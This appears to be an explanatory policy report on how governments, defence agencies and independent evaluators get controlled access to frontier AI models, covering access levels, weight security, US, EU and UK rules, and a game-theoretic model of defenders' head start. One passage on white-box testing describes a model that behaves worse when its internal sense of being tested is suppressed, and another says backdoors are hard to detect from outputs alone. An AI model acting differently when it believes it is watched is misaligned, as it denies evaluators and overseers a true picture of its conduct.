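# Controlled access to frontier AI models for defence and security evaluators, and its effects on innovation

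## What controlled access means and who receives it

Controlled access is any arrangement that limits who may use or examine an AI model, how deeply, for how long or for what purpose. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, because the same skills that help a security team repair its software also help an intruder break into it. Governments want to test these models for dangerous abilities, ideally before public release (pre-deployment evaluation), and their defence and intelligence agencies also want to use them. The companies that own the models set most of the terms, which vary considerably between recipients.

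### One model, five kinds of user

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model under two names, and explained why in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and gave a small selected group Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. Both versions have identical parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, so recipients differ in their terms of access. In April Anthropic had withheld the predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its jump in capabilities.

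Ordinary customers get Fable 5. Separate AI classifiers monitor the traffic, and when a request involves cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or appears to be an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the filters catch some harmless requests. Trusted partners, the organisations a developer has chosen to receive a restricted model, get Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters off. The first partners came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, and they pay the same price per word as the public. Anthropic stores everyone's traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

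The government tester was the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, UK AISI received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) to measure hacking ability. It also received Fable 5's final cyber safeguards to try to break them. METR, an independent evaluator that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, had narrower access. It received a pre-release version through an API (an interface that lets one program query another) and "a small amount of additional information". METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

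The defence user is the hardest to document, and the best evidence concerns Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, from two sources, that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency inside the defence department, was using Mythos Preview while senior officials of the same department called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In June Anthropic offered every Preview user an upgrade to Mythos 5. That month *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only in setup. If the report is right, the NSA received staff along with the model, which no ordinary customer's terms include. Anthropic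 acknowledges "limited visibility into government use", which makes it harder to test a model under the conditions in which officials will use it.

These positions can change. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to give UK AISI the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its September launch. A year earlier, the institute had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. The terms for users have also changed, though less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, current as of November 2026, security teams and life scientists apply for access through verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the public version, which has filters that reroute flagged questions to weaker models. The two versions still cost the same, so vetting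 rather than price separates the two groups of users.

### Testing, use and release

Testing a model and using it call for different terms of access, but the two are easy to confuse because an agency like the NSA could plausibly do both. A tester wants to know the worst a model can do, so it needs the safeguards off and perhaps access to the model's internals. Its access can end once it reports its findings. A user wants to get work done, has little need for the internals, and suffers if access stops. Glasswing partners who look for flaws in their own programs are users because they are testing the software rather than the model.

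Testers most often ask for the helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, because a refusal to write an attack does not show whether the model could write one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 records that outside evaluators receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Partners get Mythos with certain filters removed, but it is not a helpful-only model and still refuses plainly malicious requests.

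The rules for the two kinds of access also come from different sources. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, points out in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. Voluntary agreements and codes set many of the rules for testing.

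With public release, the developer no longer chooses who receives the model. The developer can still filter requests and close accounts as long as the model stays on its own servers, but it can't do either with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### Depth, information and time

What an evaluator can find out depends on the kind of access they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three dimensions: how far into the model the evaluator can reach, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. The scheme is based on published evaluation reports, standards and research papers, so private arrangements may allow deeper access than those it covers.

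The first way access varies is in depth. With **black-box access**, a tester sends requests to the model and reads its answers. Charnock and colleagues also include checkpoints, a helpful-only version of the model, its written reasoning, and the ability to turn its filters on or off. Even with these, the tester sees only text, where rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model writes a working attack on some program once in every 1,000 answers, the tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

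**Grey-box access** exposes some internal signals. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing from those probabilities. A tester who can see them can work out how likely the model is to give a particular answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ without waiting for it to turn up:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. (This covers one exact wording, and a working attack has many wordings, so sampling does not go away. The estimates do get steadier.) Grey-box access also lets the tester fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on examples of the tester's choosing, to see whether a hidden ability comes out.

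**White-box access** gives a tester full access to the model. The tester can read its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and gradients (how the output would change if values inside the network changed slightly), and can retrain it towards an objective they choose. They could, for example, find the internal pattern that accompanies "this is probably a test", suppress it, and check whether the model then behaves worse. Anthropic did this in-house with Mythos 5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator working with white-box access to a closed model.

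The terms white-, grey- and black-box access are not used consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an accident, defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's internals. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model has grey-box access by that definition but black-box access by the one Charnock and colleagues use. When a developer announces that it gave a tester "grey-box access", readers therefore still need to find out what that access included.

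The information dimension covers training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's internal test results, and its safety measures. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and comprehensive disclosure adds the full reports and transcripts. Even modest items can change a result. For example, an evaluator who can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether the model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the instructions forbade it.

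The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had one week. A week is long enough for standard prompts and public benchmarks, but usually not for building a new test or rerunning one that broke. Longer windows tie up the developer's staff and may delay a launch, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the public receives something different from what the evaluator tested.

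The dimensions of access can partly make up for one another. For example, token probabilities give an evaluator more information from each sample, which helps when time is short. But a thousand pages of documentation are little use to a team with five days, and Charnock and colleagues write that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

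### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these pieces into three levels of access, each including the one before it. They link the levels to three phrases in the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach into the model | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, retraining to the tester's own objective, direct inspection of the filters |
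| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assurances about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | Adds tool configuration, run-time settings, detailed internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested occasion | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Release decision that depends on the result |
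| Phrase in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The labels simplify what each level requires. AL1 is labelled "minimal information", yet it requires the design and performance figures of the safety filters, which the same authors elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. It also requires 20 business days, so the one-week evaluations of 2025 were too short to meet even the lowest level. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 was similar to AL1 in depth, but METR probably received less information than AL1 requires. Government testers have received more information about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), filter scores and known weaknesses, which belong nearer AL2. CAISI has continued to test safeguards since then. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable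 5*, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the revised filters on that model.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. They cite precedents for parts of it (one company offered fine-tuning, another let testers adjust the sampling), but do not cite a company that has supplied all of AL2 together. The match with the EU code is their own interpretation, and they accept that the text allows others.

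*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar-looking scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, but these grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit of a whole company, including its internal use of AI and its security. The paper also argues that auditors should have deep access. It observes that developers now grant non-public access mostly through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work.

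### What guards the evaluators, and against what

Each deeper level of access exposes more to a careless or dishonest evaluator. The mildest danger is the loss of trade secrets, and even token probabilities reveal a little. A model's final step multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers by a fixed matrix to produce scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens. However many sets of scores an evaluator collects, they can vary in at most $d$ independent directions, and counting those directions can reveal $d$, the width of the network. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

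Developers protect sensitive information mainly by having evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and showing each one only what the task requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a stricter agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider should read. Secure reading rooms and escorts are routine in other industries. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a METR red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) has already spent three weeks inside Anthropic, looking for ways that a hostile model could run there undetected.

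A signed promise does little to protect a model's parameters from theft, since anyone who copies them keeps the model permanently and can remove its refusals. The main safeguard is structured access, a term that goes back to Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). The evaluator works through an interface that can return activations or run a fine-tuning job, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes the idea further with "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks, each in a single building, with a cap on how much data may flow out. The cap can slow theft without blocking answers because the parameters are so much larger. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about three months to leak through a one-megabit-per-second line, while a page of text takes a fraction of a second. The standard lists interpretability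 work (the study of a model's internals) among the operations that need direct access to the parameters, so evaluators have to do that work inside the enclave.

Sometimes the evaluator also has secrets to protect. A government's questions about biological weapons are themselves dangerous, and a developer who saw them could train its model to pass. A hardware secure enclave is a sealed computing environment that hides its contents from the parties using it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and a UK AISI biology dataset into such an enclave. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code that both sides had approved. The run took under two hours and did not reveal the questions to Anthropic or the model's parameters to UK AISI.

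Sources disagree about how close this is to everyday use. The trial's report treats the basic research as done and the rest as engineering, though it acknowledges that the largest models will need a lot of engineering. Charnock and colleagues are more cautious, noting that such tools still have to become more efficient on large computations and that secure enclaves require all parties to be online at once. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves open whether the method can support near-white-box work without leaking anything in either direction. The design is also limited because both sides must approve code beforehand, which suits a fixed set of questions much better than it suits a tester who has just seen something odd and wants to follow it up.

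The remaining danger is that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to cause harm, for example by asking it to help with a real cyberattack. Neither secrecy terms nor enclaves around the parameters would prevent that. The relevant measures are background checks on staff, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who connected and what they did. Restricted models for partners raise the same problem. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model in April through a third-party contractor. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and does not describe any actual harm, so it is weak evidence about consequences. But it suggests that a developer can vet an organisation thoroughly and still know little about that organisation's suppliers.

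All of this takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues list security and developers' limited capacity as the main obstacles to wider access. Standard terms and a single liaison for each evaluation would help.

### What counts as innovation

Whether such controls hold back innovation depends on how innovation is defined. Here it means the new knowledge, tools, products and defences that people create with frontier models or by studying them. This includes evaluation, since a better test for a dangerous ability is a new tool. It also includes the work of people who did not get access, because a partner programme could speed up its members and slow down everyone else, and measuring only the members would show only the gain.

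No single measure captures the effect on innovation, and secrecy distorts some measures. Counts of research papers, the most obvious measure, can mislead because a partner under a non-disclosure agreement may do more research and publish less of it. Controlled access can also make published experiments impossible to repeat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that developers often replace models without notice, and then nobody can rerun the experiment. Patent counts lag because most patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, so inventions that partners made with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would start to appear around October 2027.

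Merged code, meaning changes that a software project's maintainers have accepted, appears within days and is public for open-source projects, but a corrected typo counts the same as a rewritten module. The number of new entrants (firms or research groups starting work in a field) bears most directly on the worry that restriction protects incumbents, but it also depends on how much investment is available. For defence and security, the most useful measure is the number of flaws fixed. The number of flaws found is much easier to produce but less useful, because a flaw that has been found but not fixed may leave the software's users less safe than before.

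## What the official rules and agreements provide

The US government can get access to a frontier model before its public release in two ways. The Commerce Department signs agreements with individual developers, and since June 2026 an executive order has given the NSA the leading role in a separate scheme for models with strong hacking abilities. Both are voluntary, as is the British arrangement, while the European Union backs a voluntary code with a binding law. These texts record what the parties promised but don't show whether they kept those promises, and some of the wording is too vague for an outsider to check.

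### The CAISI agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute could not have gone to court if a company had withheld a model.

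Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The secretary had also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

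Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to the same announcement. Staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret test questions.

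By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. It's hard to conclude much from the total because NIST does not break it down by company, separate pre-release from post-release tests, or explain how much work counts as one evaluation.

The word "frequently" describes a habit, and neither announcement mentions a duty to supply a version without safeguards, a minimum period of access or a right to examine a model's internals. A model with its safeguards removed meets one of the requirements for AL1, the lowest level on the scale Charnock and colleagues proposed. The announcements don't specify whether the other requirements are met.

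They also do not specify what CAISI may publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company. The May agreements covered more companies, but not all of them. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that in late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models. Public transparency may have got worse. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asks the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

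### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It favoured the NSA for testing models' hacking ability, and its third section sets up the scheme.

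As the scheme's first step, the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted. Because the threshold is based only on cyber ability, a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

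The NSA director then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The order tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean either setting the threshold or ruling on each model. Most commentators, including research groups outside government, take it to cover the ruling on each model, and the order names nobody else to make one. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who objects that a company can be given the label even if it declines to join the program.

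Under the order, a developer that takes part gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe this incorrectly as 30 days before publication. If a company planned to give its first partners a model on 1 October, government access could start on 1 September. The order does not regulate the time between partner release and public release, so the public might get the model in November, the next year or never.

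An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, and his adviser David Sacks welcomed the cut to 30 days because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". Thirty consecutive days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the maximum only just covers the EU code's 20 business days. Because the order allows "up to" 30 days, it sets no minimum. It also doesn't specify whether the 30 days include the benchmark run, which has to come first if it is to show that the model is covered.

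The order also does not specify which version of the model the government gets, and it mentions neither helpful-only models nor access to internals. Officials have since asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). This timing makes the government more likely to test what the public will receive, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any serious problems.

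Developers and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate passage directs CISA to help smaller bodies, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not explain how such a body would qualify as a partner.

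The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised clients that the details of these requirements remained to be negotiated and that developers should read them closely before opting in. It also warned that companies outside the United States may face objections from their own governments if they submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency for secret evaluation.

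### How voluntary it is

The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This stops officials from citing the section as their authority to require a licence, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, which the order's general provisions expressly preserve. The disclaimer is therefore narrower than the ban on licensing that some press coverage describes. The general provisions also state that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the scheme had become a licence requirement could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

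Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this episode, and OpenAI's later agreement to limit a launch at the government's request, to argue that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In this account, no single step amounts to a licence, but companies that have seen a competitor lose its products will treat government requests as mandatory.

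De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes, however, that an executive order can't by itself compel a company to hand over a model, because the government would need a power that Congress has already granted. The two positions are compatible, since the text is voluntary and the Center's case rests on what officials did with other powers. Pressure can also build more slowly, according to Ropes & Gray, because once most large developers join a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the standard of care by which others judge those that stay out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI firms made further voluntary promises in September, signing an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

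### The NSA as examiner and customer

The order covers only models above the threshold, but the NSA wants broader access. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not name the companies in the talks or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" might mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government environment or receiving a model to test classified networks. Kosiba's remark is very weak evidence that the scheme was operating.

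The NSA has two interests in the same models. It helps decide which ones are dangerous enough to need early review, and it also wants to use them, which a national security memorandum issued three days after the order encourages. The order does not require the government to use its early access only for testing. It leaves "use" to the negotiated terms, so its text would allow an agency to evaluate a new model and start using it in its own work within the same 30 days. A developer would therefore want to know whether the agency receiving its model planned to evaluate it, use it or do both.

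### Gaps in the American scheme

The Congressional Research Service listed several problems in July, and later reporting suggests that officials have solved few of them. The order does not define a covered frontier model. The administration finished the framework in August but has not published it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. A month later, one source told Axios that the definition was, in effect, the government telling companies that they will know such a model when they are making it.

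De Mooy accepts that parts of the benchmark should stay secret but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will face review. Export controls have long worked this way. For encryption, the government published the key length above which a product needed attention but kept its assessment methods classified. The AI equivalent could be a threshold for the computation used in training, which earlier American rules set at $10^{26}$ operations. Such a threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, since developers can train more efficiently or improve a model afterwards without crossing it. De Mooy would use it as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

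The reported definition also leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, as saying that a scheme built on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is a fair point about foreign developers, but an American company could also release an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. Because nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, the case for testing it beforehand is stronger than for a closed one.

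Closed models can also go unreviewed. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks.

The order is also weak on funding, since it relies on existing budgets. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the technical work, including the benchmark, would get and which organisations should do it.

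The last problem on its list is that, if the scheme works, federal systems will hold sensitive details of many companies' models along with data on cyber threats, which makes them an attractive target for spies and criminals. The framework seems to respond to this risk. Axios' sources described high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses a model, and limits on employees' access during the review. (Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own, in which case the limits would restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased model.) It is unclear from press accounts whether the government would hold a copy of the parameters. If it did, logs could help identify a thief only after the parameters had been stolen.

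### Who checks the NSA, and who counts as a trusted partner

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, raises different objections. The NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It could give the label to a harmless model, which would waste the developer's time and the government's effort, or fail to label a dangerous one, which could then reach the public without the necessary safeguards. Secrecy makes the second mistake, a false negative, harder to notice because outsiders can't rerun the test. Liu adds that companies have little reason to join because they can't see what the test measures or check that the NSA treats competitors alike.

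Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government under contracts restricting outside business. The agencies would still write the benchmark. One of the centres would then run it on the developer's model in a secure environment and report, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or has an undetermined result. The NSA director would still make the final decision, but would have to do so with the centre's test record on file. Liu did not choose CAISI for this role because its small budget might not allow enough evaluations within the 30 days.

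The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards. It assumes 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. At that rate, each would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million once the scheme is running. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, under 1% of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows the defence department to buy from such centres. Liu calls the staffing figure "very general and hypothetical" and wants the department to estimate it formally, so these numbers are useful mainly as a rough guide to scale.

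The plan would separate testing from judging, which is an improvement, but it would not make the testers fully independent. Although the centres do not depend on AI companies for revenue, their sponsor would be the defence department, which includes the NSA. Developers would still be unable to read the benchmark used to test their models.

The memo also criticises the order for setting no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the strongest models gives the chosen partners a commercial advantage. Liu expects that, without criteria, existing relationships will determine who is chosen, at the expense of smaller infrastructure firms. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry set up in 2021, is a precedent. It published no clear membership rules and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security vendors. CISA's own advisory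 committee later said the collaborative should explain how to join. Such a process tends to miss organisations like the rural hospitals and community banks that the order mentions.

Liu suggests that NIST publish criteria for partners after public comment. A partner would need a specific security use for the model, the capacity to protect it, and a record of how it used the model. Its commercial gain should also match the public benefit. A business relationship with the developer would not be enough to qualify. Drafting the criteria would have a one-time cost of about $2.5 million, and maintaining them would cost under $1 million a year. Most of the criteria look checkable, but the one on commercial gain does not, because nobody has a good way to weigh a bank's advantage over its competitors against the attacks it avoids.

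Timing may be an obstacle to this part of the plan, though cost hardly is. Liu wanted the criteria in place before the government chose any partners, but De Mooy had already written in August that roughly 100 organisations had access under a selection process with no published rules. The order meets none of De Mooy's other demands, which are a fixed maximum review period with release as the default when it expires, written reasons for every decision, and a route of appeal.

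### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents to regulators. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies may refuse to sign it, as Meta did that month, but they must then comply by other means.

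Signatories to the code commit to giving evaluators adequate information, adequate time and "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate". They are supposed to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer picks the evaluators. The code gives outside testers as a group a stronger claim to access than the American order does, since the order does not mention them, but it does not entitle any particular tester to a model.

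Under the Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can fine a company that refuses. The agreements and the order give neither CAISI nor the NSA a comparable power.

UK AISI is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament entitles it to see a model. It depends on the consent of developers, several of which agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Developers have sometimes given the institute very deep access. According to Axios, the NSA's counterparts in the UK said in April that they had access to Mythos Preview through the institute. But when Anthropic declined to provide Mythos 5.1 before its launch, the institute had no legal means to require it.

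US rules may now also affect British access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

| Who gets access | What the text provides | When | Legal force | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Major new models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements | No announced duty to publish; reported instruction to stop |
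| NSA and other US agencies | Covered frontier models, on terms to be negotiated | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Voluntary, except for the label | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |
| Trusted partners under the US order | Early access to covered frontier models | After the government | Joint choice by developer and government | No published criteria |
| Evaluators under the EU code | "Appropriate" access, normally with at least 20 business days | Mainly before release | Voluntary code backed by a binding Act | Reports to the Commission, with public summaries where necessary |
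| UK AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to | Usually before release | Consent only | No statutory duty to publish |

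## Why restriction could help or harm innovation: the theory

The American order gives "secure innovation" as a reason for early access, which assumes that withholding a model from most people can lead to more useful inventions and repairs overall. That could be true, depending mainly on how much the people with early access get done before attackers catch up, and on what everyone else would have done with the model in the meantime.

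### The defender's head start

Developers say they restrict access to give defenders time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of large technology companies in the hope that defenders could strengthen their systems first. A model that finds unknown flaws helps whoever has it. If defenders get it first and fix the flaws they find, attackers who get it later have less to exploit.

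The idea of giving defenders early access to a model comes from responsible disclosure, the custom by which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and keeps quiet for a while, usually 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the custom works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker patches it before someone else rediscovers it, and working backwards from the patch to an attack takes longer than installing the patch. AI weakens all three conditions because anyone with a capable model can search for the same flaw cheaply. The paper therefore proposes giving defenders a head start in using the model, instead of a head start in fixing each flaw.

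They treat the release as a game. The developer chooses a number of weeks, $W$, during which only the defender has the new model. Defender and attacker then race on each flaw, taking one action a week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a working attack). The defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Every action except shipping succeeds with some probability $\kappa$ that depends on the AI model in hand, so a step takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. The estimates Landolt and colleagues use for $\kappa$ give these average times for a single flaw:

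| Model in use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps and gains more. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week and leaves the defender about as badly off as before. What helps the defender is the gap between the two sides. The developer picks the window that maximises

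$$U(W) = u(W) - c\,W$$

where $u(W)$ is the defender's welfare and $c$ is the cost of each week's delay. With two flaws in play, the best window is 24 weeks, or 168 days, and attacks fall to 0.27 per week.

The 24-week figure deserves little weight. It drops to 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two, and real software has thousands. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data for $c$, so they chose a value from the range in which the trade-off has a non-trivial answer. The success rates came from five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1. The finding that some head start is best is more robust than the estimate of its length. It held in 80% to 95% of random draws from the estimated rates.

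The game also assumes that attackers are stuck one generation behind, which critics of restriction dispute. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points to tests by the security startup Aisle in which all eight cheap open-weight models tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that had been used to showcase Mythos. Aisle gave its models the relevant code, though, which removed most of the work of searching a whole operating system for the flaw. Even so, a better model gives no advantage when a worse one is good enough for the task, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), and a cheap one may win where the volume of attacks decides the outcome.

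The game also has only one defender, so no defender is left without access, whereas in reality most organisations are. A bank outside the partner programme can't scan its own code with the restricted model, while attackers keep using whatever they have. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which favours giving defenders privileged access, uses the term "offensive overhang" for the danger of denying such models to defenders altogether.

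Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, also support the head start but think it will be wasted without a plan for using it. Models are currently better at finding flaws than at getting patches written, tested and installed, and hospitals and utilities often lack the staff to install them. They propose that governments decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that work in a water plant or a hospital, and send engineers to set them up. If they are right, restriction gives defenders time to repair software, but the repairs depend on funding that access rules don't provide.

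### Deeper testing and more confident buyers

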